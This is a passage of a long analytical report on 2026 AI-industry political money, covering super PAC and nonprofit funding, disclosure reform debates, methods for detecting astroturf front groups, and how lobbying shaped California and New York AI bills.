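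The complaint makes a strong circumstantial case that the super PACs are hiding their vendors. It does not show that they are hiding donors, which people often assume when they hear about Delaware companies. Vendors matter because a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC can pass plans between them, which is a kind of coordination the law forbids. The secrecy may also have an ordinary explanation, as Campaign Legal Center itself suggests that some firms don't want to be seen working against AI rules or for a network that helps both parties.

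Money given to Build American AI is much harder to trace. The super PAC Leading the Future must report any gift it makes to the group, but no public filing has to name other donors. The group says it has $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers, starting in three battleground states (Moore 2026, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*). NOTUS traced only $5 million of that to Leading the Future, and even that amount is hard to reconcile with the super PAC's balance at the end of 2025, which leaves room for little beyond the two $5 million transfers to super PACs. The public can therefore identify the source of at most a tenth of the $50 million.

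### Public First's accounts and Anthropic's gifts

Public First's network is built the other way around, with a nonprofit at the center and super PACs that depend on it.

| Group | Money in | Money out or on hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public First Action (nonprofit) | More than $80 million by its own count in June 2026, then another $20 million from Anthropic in July | $24.3 million to the three super PACs below |
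| Public First PAC | $1 million from the nonprofit, and most of the rest from individuals, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Democratic races) | $15.4 million from the nonprofit and $4 million from Public First PAC | $1.3 million left at the end of June |
| Defending Our Values PAC (Republican races) | $7.9 million from the nonprofit, $300,000 from Public First PAC and smaller gifts from individuals | $315,000 left at the end of June |

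The transfers come from the FEC records that Koltai compiled, and the balances come from Axios. Totals for these accounts could also count money twice, because Public First PAC passed $4.3 million to its two sister committees. The $80 million in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) needs the same caution as Leading the Future's totals, because it is the group's own number and no filing yet confirms it.

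Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are public only because the company announced them. It gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. For two months, most observers assumed that the February gift would pay for election advertisements. In April a spokesperson said that Anthropic had barred its use to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported. Under the broader terms in the July announcement, both gifts are for public education and policy work, and Public First Action may not use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026).

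Anthropic's money should therefore go to the nonprofit, which would then spend it on things like advertisements about AI policy, polls or lobbyists. In July, for example, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The terms appear to allow such spending, though no public record shows whose money paid for the project.

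If Public First Action kept to those terms, the $24.3 million it sent to its super PACs came from other donors. By June it claimed to have raised $60 million beyond what Anthropic had given, which would be enough to cover those transfers. But nobody outside the group can check who those donors are, so a larger share of the election money is anonymous on this side than on Leading the Future's, whose super PACs run almost entirely on money from named people and firms. Transformer made a similar comparison, noting that Build American AI is not Leading the Future's main tool for influencing elections.

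The limits on Anthropic's gifts are real but weaker than they sound, because money for public education lets a group move its unrestricted money into elections. If Public First Action would have spent $40 million on education anyway, Anthropic's gifts freed $40 million for other uses. If it would have spent less, some of the money added to its educational work. Nobody outside the group knows which is true. The terms are also a private agreement, and neither party has to show in any public register that it kept them.

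Anthropic's staff and executives can give to elections in their own names. Amodei's $1 million came with no such restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First PAC more than $2 million in the second quarter. Anthropic employees can also voluntarily give up to $5,000 a year each to AnthroPAC, a conventional company PAC that can give directly to candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

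### Disclosure reform and the objections to it

In a September 2026 study, Campaign Legal Center treats both networks as parts of one influence operation that copies the cryptocurrency industry's. It describes the more than $180 million it counted as "an open effort to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies." That description doesn't fit Anthropic's $40 million, which Public First Action may not spend on electing anyone. Campaign Legal Center also asserts that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for," which payment records alone can't establish.

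Its proposals don't depend on that claim. It recommends stronger transparency rules and better enforcement of the requirement that outside groups act independently of candidates. It describes these as partial fixes and ultimately favors overturning the legal framework behind unlimited election spending, including *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed such spending by corporations. That would take a constitutional amendment or a very different Court.

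Disclosure has better prospects in court. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favors disclosure rules, points out that the justices in *Citizens United* also held, by 8 to 1, that the government can require political spenders to name their donors. The main proposal, the DISCLOSE Act, would make groups that spend on federal elections name their large donors, and would trace money that one group passes to another. Versions of it have passed the House several times. Political advertisements would also have to identify the top funders of the outside groups behind them, according to the *DISCLOSE Act of 2026 One Pager* (2026) from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's office.

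The bill would probably have exposed the donors behind Public First Action's $24.3 million. But a group could pay for its election work from a separate fund and name only the donors to that fund, so Anthropic's restricted gifts could still have gone undisclosed. An advertisement for data centers that mentioned no candidate would probably also fall outside the bill. Naming donors would not reveal the payees that the Delaware companies conceal.

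Opponents of disclosure requirements argue that people have a right to support a cause without exposing themselves to retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, whose members had faced violence and lost their jobs. In 2021, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed earlier versions of the DISCLOSE Act partly because they reached beyond campaign advertising to groups that criticize officials over policy. That objection has some force against the 2026 bill, which also covers advertisements that "promote or attack a candidate" without asking for a vote. During an election year, much ordinary criticism of a legislator's position on AI could fit that description.

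Supporters answer that the bill lets people who don't want to fund election work keep their names private, and that it does not target small donors. The comparison between a venture capitalist who gives $12.5 million and an NAACP member in 1950s Alabama is weak. But some large donors to AI groups may have more ordinary reasons to worry about disclosure. For example, an engineer at an AI company who gives $20,000 to a group that wants to regulate that company might reasonably fear losing their job.

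Brockman's case shows how disclosure can put pressure on a donor. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that his donations were public, OpenAI employees objected to them, and he dropped the second $25 million. Supporters of disclosure can reasonably call this accountability, while opponents can point out that a less powerful donor would have found the same pressure much harder to bear.

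The privacy argument is weaker for vendors because federal law already requires political committees to name the businesses they pay. A clear rule on when a committee must list its contractors' suppliers would close most of the disclosure gap, if the FEC has enough members to enforce it.

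## How front groups are detected

Public filings miss sponsors who give through nonprofits or pay through layers of contractors, so journalists and advocacy groups look for evidence such as shared staff, shared website code and suspiciously similar posts. To call a group a front, they need to show both that a sponsor funds or controls it and that the group hides or downplays this. Most methods help show only one of these.

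### The net neutrality comments

The methods are easier to judge against a case in which investigators eventually learned most of the truth. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster service. It received more than 22 million comments. *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

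Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and their trade groups, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents a comment. According to internal documents, the campaign aimed to create an appearance of "widespread grassroots support" that would give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) adds that the coalition hired six lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details, to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Almost all of these firms made up the responses instead.

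One order went from the coalition to a political consultancy, then to a second company, and then to a small Californian advertising firm, which reported that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part. None of those people had agreed to anything, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign*. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database posted online, and most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC proceeding. BuzzFeed News had published similar findings in 2019, two years before James confirmed them. Three other lead generators agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited profits.

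James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, although the campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs and concealed the industry's role. More than half of the fake comments supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old college student sent 7.7 million of them using automated software and what Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* describes as fictional identities. The investigators could not identify who sent another 1.6 million. A large volume of fake support is therefore not, by itself, a sign of industry funding.

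### Money, staff and vendors

Payment records are the most direct evidence of a sponsor, and the reporters who exposed Citizens for Fire Safety searched public ones. James's office also obtained internal documents. But a payment doesn't show that the sponsor decided what the group would do, since many advocacy groups take money from companies that already agree with them. Finding no payment proves even less when the group can legally keep its donors' names private.

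When a group's funding is hidden, investigators look for links to its suspected sponsor, such as shared founders, lawyers, consultants or mailing addresses. Shared lawyers are stronger evidence than shared consultants, because a company's lawyers are unlikely to set up a political committee on an issue the company cares about without its approval. A consulting firm may have dozens of clients with nothing else in common. Few firms run Republican or Democratic campaigns, so some matches will occur by chance.

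Joining several such matches into a chain is especially risky. Suppose a public relations firm runs a website, the firm works for a consultancy, and the consultancy's chief executive also runs a super PAC. All of that could be true even if nobody at the super PAC had heard of the website.

### Website code and copied text

Website owners often reveal more than they mean to. The code a site sends to visitors' browsers may include labels for internal tools, registration records show when someone acquired a web address, and a link may pass through a tracking service that counts clicks for a particular customer. Such evidence is useful because other people can check it, at least until the owner takes it down.

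Features shared between websites usually identify whoever built the sites. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston mentions that Leading the Future's websites share many legal and technical features with those of other clients of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. This is good evidence that Targeted Victory worked on the sites, but it isn't evidence that the firm's clients work together, because agencies reuse their own templates.

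Investigators also compare texts, as Kearns and her coauthors did when they matched the sugar industry's report with the government's, line by line. In January 2026, Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* pointed to suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers who opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would keep advanced AI chips out of China. Close matches show that the writers had a common source, and a shared factual error or unusual phrase is much better evidence of this than a shared argument. Such matches don't show that anyone was paid, because campaigns of every kind hand out sample letters and talking points, and sincere people copy them.

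Copied text may also become a rarer clue. Soon after James published her findings, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the FCC scheme because it was fairly crude, and that AI could produce huge numbers of comments that each look genuine. Software that recognizes AI writing is only a partial answer, because at best it shows that AI was used, and many real citizens now use AI to help them write to officials.

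### Accounts that post together

Social media researchers have the best statistics on detection because of a South Korean court case. During the 2012 presidential election, South Korea's intelligence service secretly ran Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary citizens, and prosecutors later produced a list of them. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020), Franziska Keller, David Schoch, Sebastian Stier and JungHwan Yang compared the listed accounts with regular users who were posting at the same time. Signs of coordination between accounts were more informative than the characteristics of a single account, which researchers use to spot automated bots. The clearest sign was co-tweeting, in which several accounts post the same message at almost the same moment.

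Accounts run by people paid to pose as citizens tend to look alike, partly because those people have little reason to put effort into the work. They copy and paste, and they follow the same instructions as their colleagues. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter*, therefore advise looking at groups of suspicious accounts instead of judging them one at a time.

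*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test, covering all the campaigns in a database that Twitter had published. On average, 74% of the accounts in a campaign had posted or reposted the same message at about the same time as another account, while hardly any regular users did so. This result would be circular if Twitter had found the campaigns by looking for the same pattern, but in an earlier comparison of eight campaigns, Keller and colleagues saw signs that Twitter had not searched for co-tweeting as they defined it.

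When few accounts are fake, even a test with a small error rate can flag mostly innocent users. If 100,000 accounts discuss a bill and 200 of them belong to a hidden campaign, a test that catches 74% of the campaign's accounts will find 148. If the test also wrongly flags one in every 200 of the other accounts, it will flag about 500 innocent users, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged accounts will belong to the campaign. If it wrongly flags only one in 10,000, more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts will belong to the campaign. The lower error rate is often realistic because regular users rarely co-tweet, but not when a campaign asks its supporters to click a button and post a ready-made message.

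The method finds coordination but doesn't identify who is behind it. Companies that run AI models have evidence that outsiders lack. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, which the company banned. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta points out that many Americans have real worries about electricity prices and water, which the accounts exploited but didn't create, and she credits OpenAI with making the same point. The operations therefore don't show that opposition to AI data centers is foreign.

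Searching for co-tweeting, in which accounts post the same message at nearly the same time, would miss most of the AI campaigns exposed in 2026, because they paid real people to post under their own names, at different times and partly in their own words.

### The Wire by Acutus

The main investigator of these campaigns, Tyler Johnston, has a side in the dispute. He runs The Midas Project, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules for AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where most of the findings appeared. He also writes that the political operation he investigates has used an anonymous account to attack him. His involvement is a reason to be careful with his inferences, but not to dismiss evidence that others can check, such as website code. He also probably pays less attention to hidden sponsors on his own side.

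In April 2026 a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen offered only a written interview. He wrote for The Wire by Acutus, a site that had published 94 articles since late December. The site described its work as independent reporting but named no editors or owners. Calvin passed the email to Johnston.

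The evidence that AI wrote the site's articles is very strong. A commercial detector classified 69% of them as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's own code supports this result. It contained a button labeled "Generate Story Draft," instructions for an "AI interviewer," and a public record of how each article was made. An automated reviewer marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the operators published every one. Software apparently conducted the site's interview with a Harvard Business School professor.

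The evidence about who ran it is weaker. Johnston infers that the operator was Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm in New Hampshire. Many articles favored interests on the firm's client list, one quoted its president as an expert, and he had written or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to the site. Johnston then connects the site to Leading the Future because Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Such indirect connections can mislead, and Johnston hedges this one with "If I'm right," although his headline is less cautious.

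Leading the Future then partly confirmed the connection. Obsolete, a publication strongly critical of OpenAI's leaders, quotes the network's reply: "It appears that a third-party vendor used [Acutus] without our knowledge." The network said it had ended its contract with the vendor. Nobody has shown that the network's leaders knew, or established how much money reached the site or which articles the vendor was responsible for.

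Acutus looks more like a service that a public relations firm offered to many customers than Leading the Future's own publication. Only about 15% of its articles dealt with AI, while others promoted drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates. It was still a front, because readers had no way to know about any of the customers. It reached very few people. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reported that by August Acutus had published nothing new since Johnston's article, and called the site a failure by every metric.

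### Build American AI's influencers and anonymous accounts

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, discovered the next case when a marketing agency called SM4 offered her a paid job. She reported the offer in WIRED. According to the excerpts in Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), influencers could earn $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat. The client was Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network. It supplied sample lines, one of which ended "I'm Team USA!!!"

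Lorenz's evidence is much stronger than a chain of client lists. Lorenz had the offer itself, and a staff member at the agency explained its purpose. Several other influencers described similar approaches. Lorenz also quoted a Build American AI briefing document that set out a plan to move from left-leaning lifestyle and family influencers to political commentators and business leaders.

It is harder to say whether this was astroturfing. Two parenting influencers labeled their posts about American AI as advertisements but didn't say who had paid for them. Viewers of a video about family organization would probably assume the unnamed sponsor was a software company, not a political group funded by AI investors. QuitGPT accused the network of paying influencers to spread fear of China. It was right about the payments, but these two videos were not presented as unprompted opinion.

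Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that posed as opponents of each other. One, "Doomers are dumb," mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer," imitated one of those people and used violent language. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, it posted a picture of an assault rifle, according to Obsolete. People associated with the super PAC had blamed that kind of rhetoric for the attacks.

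In June, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The admission doesn't establish who approved the posts, so a headline from the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, goes further than the admission. Leading the Future may have paid for the work without anyone there having asked for those posts.

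The network has blamed a vendor twice, and the excuse could be true both times. The broadband companies may not have known what their contractors were doing either. But the claim gets harder to accept when it is repeated. Acutus, the influencer campaign and the anonymous accounts all came to light within about two months, and Lorenz reported that the agency behind the influencer campaign said it answered directly to Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders. Even if each vendor acted alone, the network kept hiring firms that deceived people on its behalf, and it ended at least one contract only after outsiders had exposed the work.

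### Urban Legend

Tracked links led to a much larger set of paid posts. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably earned money by promoting articles about AI in at least two dozen campaigns. They appear to have worked through Urban Legend, a marketing company with a pool of right-wing influencers.

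When a reader clicked on one of these posts, the link passed briefly through an address at mycreator.studio before reaching the article. The address carried a code for the influencer and the campaign. Two facts tie the address to Urban Legend. An older web domain that WIRED linked to the company in 2022 sent readers through the same address, and many of the final links list "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Model Republic found more than 8,000 posts that used the system, most of them on subjects other than AI.

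The posts almost certainly went through Urban Legend's tracking system. The company's terms in 2023 promised creators a fee for each click, sign-up or similar action, which strongly suggests that the influencers were paid for the posts. But no payment records have surfaced, and Model Republic sensibly writes "likely." Urban Legend declined to comment.

Who the clients were is mostly guesswork. One post carried an advertising label and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, and several defended Nvidia's chip sales to China. Those posts benefited both Nvidia and the Trump administration, which had approved the sales, so knowing who benefited doesn't tell us who paid. Many of the promoted articles attacked OpenAI as well as Anthropic for being "woke," and it would be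 odd for a network funded by OpenAI's president to pay for that. Three of the articles urged caution about AI, so someone who favors safety rules may also have been a client.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The front group most clearly linked to OpenAI supported child safety regulation. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that advises parents about media, announced that they would merge their rival California ballot measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required AI companies to estimate users' ages and add protections for children. OpenAI supported the measure openly. In March, child safety and civil liberties organizations, including EPIC (2026), wrote to ask OpenAI to withdraw it because they thought it was too narrow and too restrictive of families' right to sue.

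The San Francisco Standard described the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigned for the initiative, as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The coalition did not mention OpenAI on its website or in its messages to child safety groups. According to privacy company Mysterium VPN's summary of the Standard's reporting, three OpenAI lawyers had formed the committee the day before the January announcement, and its February emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense."

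Some organizations joined the campaign without realizing that OpenAI was funding it. Wilkins reported in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that at least two withdrew when they found out. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, who had declined to join, objected to letting OpenAI set the rules for its own dealings with children. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment before publication.

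This coalition fits the definition of a front group better than Acutus does. OpenAI's money and lawyers created it, with no vendor to blame. OpenAI's interest was obvious, and the coalition didn't tell the people it approached about OpenAI's role. The best defense is that child safety groups could have learned from the news in January that OpenAI was behind the ballot measure. But the coalition was asking those groups to lend it their reputations, so it should have told them directly. Like the flame retardant makers, OpenAI hid its role in a campaign for a safety rule.

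### OpenAI's statement against astroturfing

On 1 June 2026, after its employees raised questions about Leading the Future, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). OpenAI wrote that groups campaigning on AI should "be honest about whom they represent, and not use tactics like astroturfing." It also denied that it directs Leading the Future or can see into its operations, and described Greg Brockman's support for the network as personal.

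The standard is good, and the coalition's emails four months earlier would not have met it. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't mention the coalition but says it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates. That can be literally true, because a committee formed to support a state ballot measure is a different kind of organization.

OpenAI's account of Leading the Future is harder to assess. On 3 May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told a reporter by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future and OpenAI both told Transformer that the company had never funded any part of the network. OpenAI added that its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had given advice when the super PAC was starting but had no current role.

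Both versions may be honest. Election filings list Brockman and his wife, not OpenAI, as donors to the super PAC, and Leamer may have used the company's name as shorthand for its president. The filings don't show who funds Build American AI, whose donors are private. But Leamer was well placed to know who paid for his project and had no obvious reason to invent a funder.

### A checklist for any advocacy group

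Five questions cover most of what the methods can reveal, and they apply equally well to groups that favor regulation. The fairest comparison is between the two networks' nonprofits, because both can keep their donors private.

| Question | Build American AI (light rules) | Public First Action (stronger safeguards) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | Leading the Future, and donors it need not name | Anthropic, and donors it need not name |
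| Who decides? | Moffatt and Vlasto, according to Leading the Future. Leamer wrote that funders "have a say" | Brad Carson runs it, but Anthropic's terms keep its gifts out of elections |
| Are there real members? | It advertises nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, recruited largely through paid advertising | Unclear. Anthropic gave about two-fifths of the money the group has announced |
| Is sponsorship disclosed? | Not in some of its influencers' posts, and not on its vendor's anonymous accounts | Anthropic announced its own gifts, but most other donors are anonymous |
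| Would it ever oppose its funder? | It backed an Illinois safety bill that another group funded by Andreessen Horowitz opposed, but only after OpenAI had backed it | No clear test so far |

Secret donors alone don't make either nonprofit a front group, but Build American AI's record is worse because its vendors also disguised who was speaking. The million supporters deserve less suspicion than Johnston gives them. Advertising can recruit people who sincerely agree, as Uber's campaigns did, but a name on a list is weak evidence of how much that person cares.

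The last question is the most informative and the hardest to answer, because it requires a public disagreement between a group and its funders. Build American AI's funders disagreed over Illinois, so any position it took would have disappointed one of them. For Public First Action, the test would be a serious safety bill that Anthropic opposed.

It's easier to find out who funds a group when it is a super PAC. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current OpenAI employees have given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favor tighter safety rules. They gave under their own names to a group created partly to counter a network that their company's president funds, so these donors, at least, are plainly not acting for their employer's leadership.

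## What happened to AI bills that companies opposed

The text of the bills is the best public evidence of whether a campaign worked, as opposed to who paid for it. Legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, often with analyses that list its supporters and opponents, so anyone can check whether the text moved toward companies' requests after they made them.

### What a bill's versions can show

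A researcher puts the versions of a bill in order, dates each change, and lists what each group had requested by then. Political scientists call the result "preference attainment." The term rightly avoids implying influence, because a group can get what it wanted without having caused it.

Legislators narrow bills for many reasons, such as a clumsy first draft, a veto threat from the governor, or a milder recommendation from the state's own experts. Companies and officials can also reach the same view independently. CSIS sees an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. Two laws may have similar wording because of that consensus.

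Companies' stated positions are an imperfect guide to their influence too. A lobbyist who expects to compromise will ask for more than the client needs, and a company that lost may praise the final law to seem reasonable. Comparing versions of a bill also misses any influence that came before the first draft, such as when a sponsor leaves out liability because last year's bill died over it.

The inference that a company's lobbying changed a bill is strongest when the change comes soon after the company requests it, uses the same unusual wording, and has no other obvious supporter. Looking at the requests that legislators refused also helps, because a list of successes alone makes any lobby look powerful.

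### California's training-data law

The best-documented case, though a small one, is California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the bill from its introduction in January 2024.

Early revisions expanded the bill's disclosure requirements to cover personal and consumer information, dataset statistics and any changes developers had made to the data. The Assembly's privacy committee reasoned that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what had gone into AI products, and considered the requirements modest. The California Labor Federation later supported the bill because employers might use AI to judge workers. But opposition also grew, and the requirements were cut back.

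| Stage | What opponents objected to | What legislators changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly committees | Technical feasibility, vague definitions and weak protection of trade secrets | They narrowed the definition of AI and replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" |
| Assembly floor and move to the Senate | Harm to competition, and open-ended phrases such as "but not limited to" | They added exemptions, such as AI that operates aircraft, and let developers give the amount of data as a general range |
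| Senate judiciary committee and Senate floor | Coverage of low-risk AI, and a broad definition of "system or service" | They limited the bill to generative AI and put the duty on a system's original developer |

Legislators repeatedly narrowed the bill after opponents objected, probably in response to those objections. Opponents also wanted the duty to cover only high-risk AI, but the final law covers generative AI regardless of its risk.

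The aim of improving the bill's drafting could explain some of the changes. The original definition of AI was broad, and a legislator with no interest in pleasing companies might have narrowed it. That explanation fits the "high-level summary" less well, because the change lets even the largest developers reveal less about the products the bill was meant to cover.

The law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Google posted brief, general statements, while Anthropic gave more detail. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosed enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright. Despite the concessions in Sacramento, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to give away trade secrets. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect Kids and Consumers*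 lists the law among the state measures that a proposed federal ban would have overridden.

### SB 1047

California's main fight in 2024 was over SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to guard against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the attorney general could have sued those that did not comply. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Supporters included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

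In August 2024 an Assembly committee amended SB 1047, California State Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, to remove a planned state office for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The committee also restricted the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in a July letter, and Wiener said publicly that he had accepted a number of its proposals.

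A dated request, matching changes and the sponsor's acknowledgment are about as much evidence of Anthropic's influence as this method can produce. But Anthropic was open to supporting the bill, and after the amendments it concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill within a week of the amendments.

The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. That objection is a reason to regulate more models, which Andreessen Horowitz did not want. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Opponents had made a similar argument for months, saying that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of models.

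Newsom's veto gave opponents the outcome they wanted, partly for reasons they didn't share. He may have meant the reasons he gave, or he may have worried about losing an industry that pays a large share of the state's taxes. The bill's text doesn't show which, because a veto leaves no later draft to compare. Newsom had signed the much milder training-data bill over industry objections one day earlier, so he was not simply vetoing every bill the companies opposed.

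### SB 53

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which kept SB 1047's requirement to publish safety frameworks but dropped most of its liability provisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar shift from liability toward transparency in bills in California, New York and Michigan, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. If industry opposition weakened SB 53, much of that effect came before the bill was written.

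Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the CCIA, opposed it. OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Legislators adopted only a small part of OpenAI's proposal. The final law lets the state accept an equivalent federal process for reporting incidents, but signing the EU code doesn't exempt a company from any of the law's requirements.

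The clearest late concession was dropping the yearly outside audits, which companies had disliked. City & State New York (2025) attributes "significant changes" in the bill to requests from wealthy and powerful AI developers. Those requests plausibly explain the loss of the audits, but they don't explain the law as a whole well. The academics Newsom had asked for advice published their report in June 2025, and Wiener built the transparency requirements around it. The report favored independent checks on companies' claims, so it explains what stayed in the bill better than what was removed. Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last attempt, and would probably have written a cautious bill even without lobbying.

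### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, had consulted the industry early. Bores gave the leading AI companies a draft long before he introduced the bill and a second draft in December 2024, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some companies responded in detail, while others chose not to comment.

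After failing to stop New York's RAISE Act in the legislature, industry groups lobbied Governor Hochul. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) names among them NetChoice, a trade association, and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs. The network had spent more than $300,000 opposing the bill, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills of this kind.

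New York's process helped them in two ways, the San Francisco Public Press reports. The governor could wait until the end of the year to act, six months after the vote, and she could negotiate "chapter amendments," signing a bill on condition that legislators change it afterward. In December, Hochul crossed out the entire text and proposed a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators rejected that version and won back some of what she had cut. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

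| | Version passed in June 2025 | Version after the 2026 amendments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
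| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Dedicated state office | None | An oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The most important loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models, which the governor and legislators removed during negotiations, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Without it, the law mainly sets documentation and reporting requirements for developers. The new office and the shorter reporting deadline are improvements over California's law.

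Hochul signed a version of the bill even though NetChoice and its allies wanted her to reject it, so she was not simply turning industry demands into law. She also had a legitimate reason to copy California, because it is harder to complain of a patchwork of state laws when two large states have nearly the same rules. That argument was especially useful the week she signed, when President Trump was preparing an order against state AI laws. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the result on those grounds.

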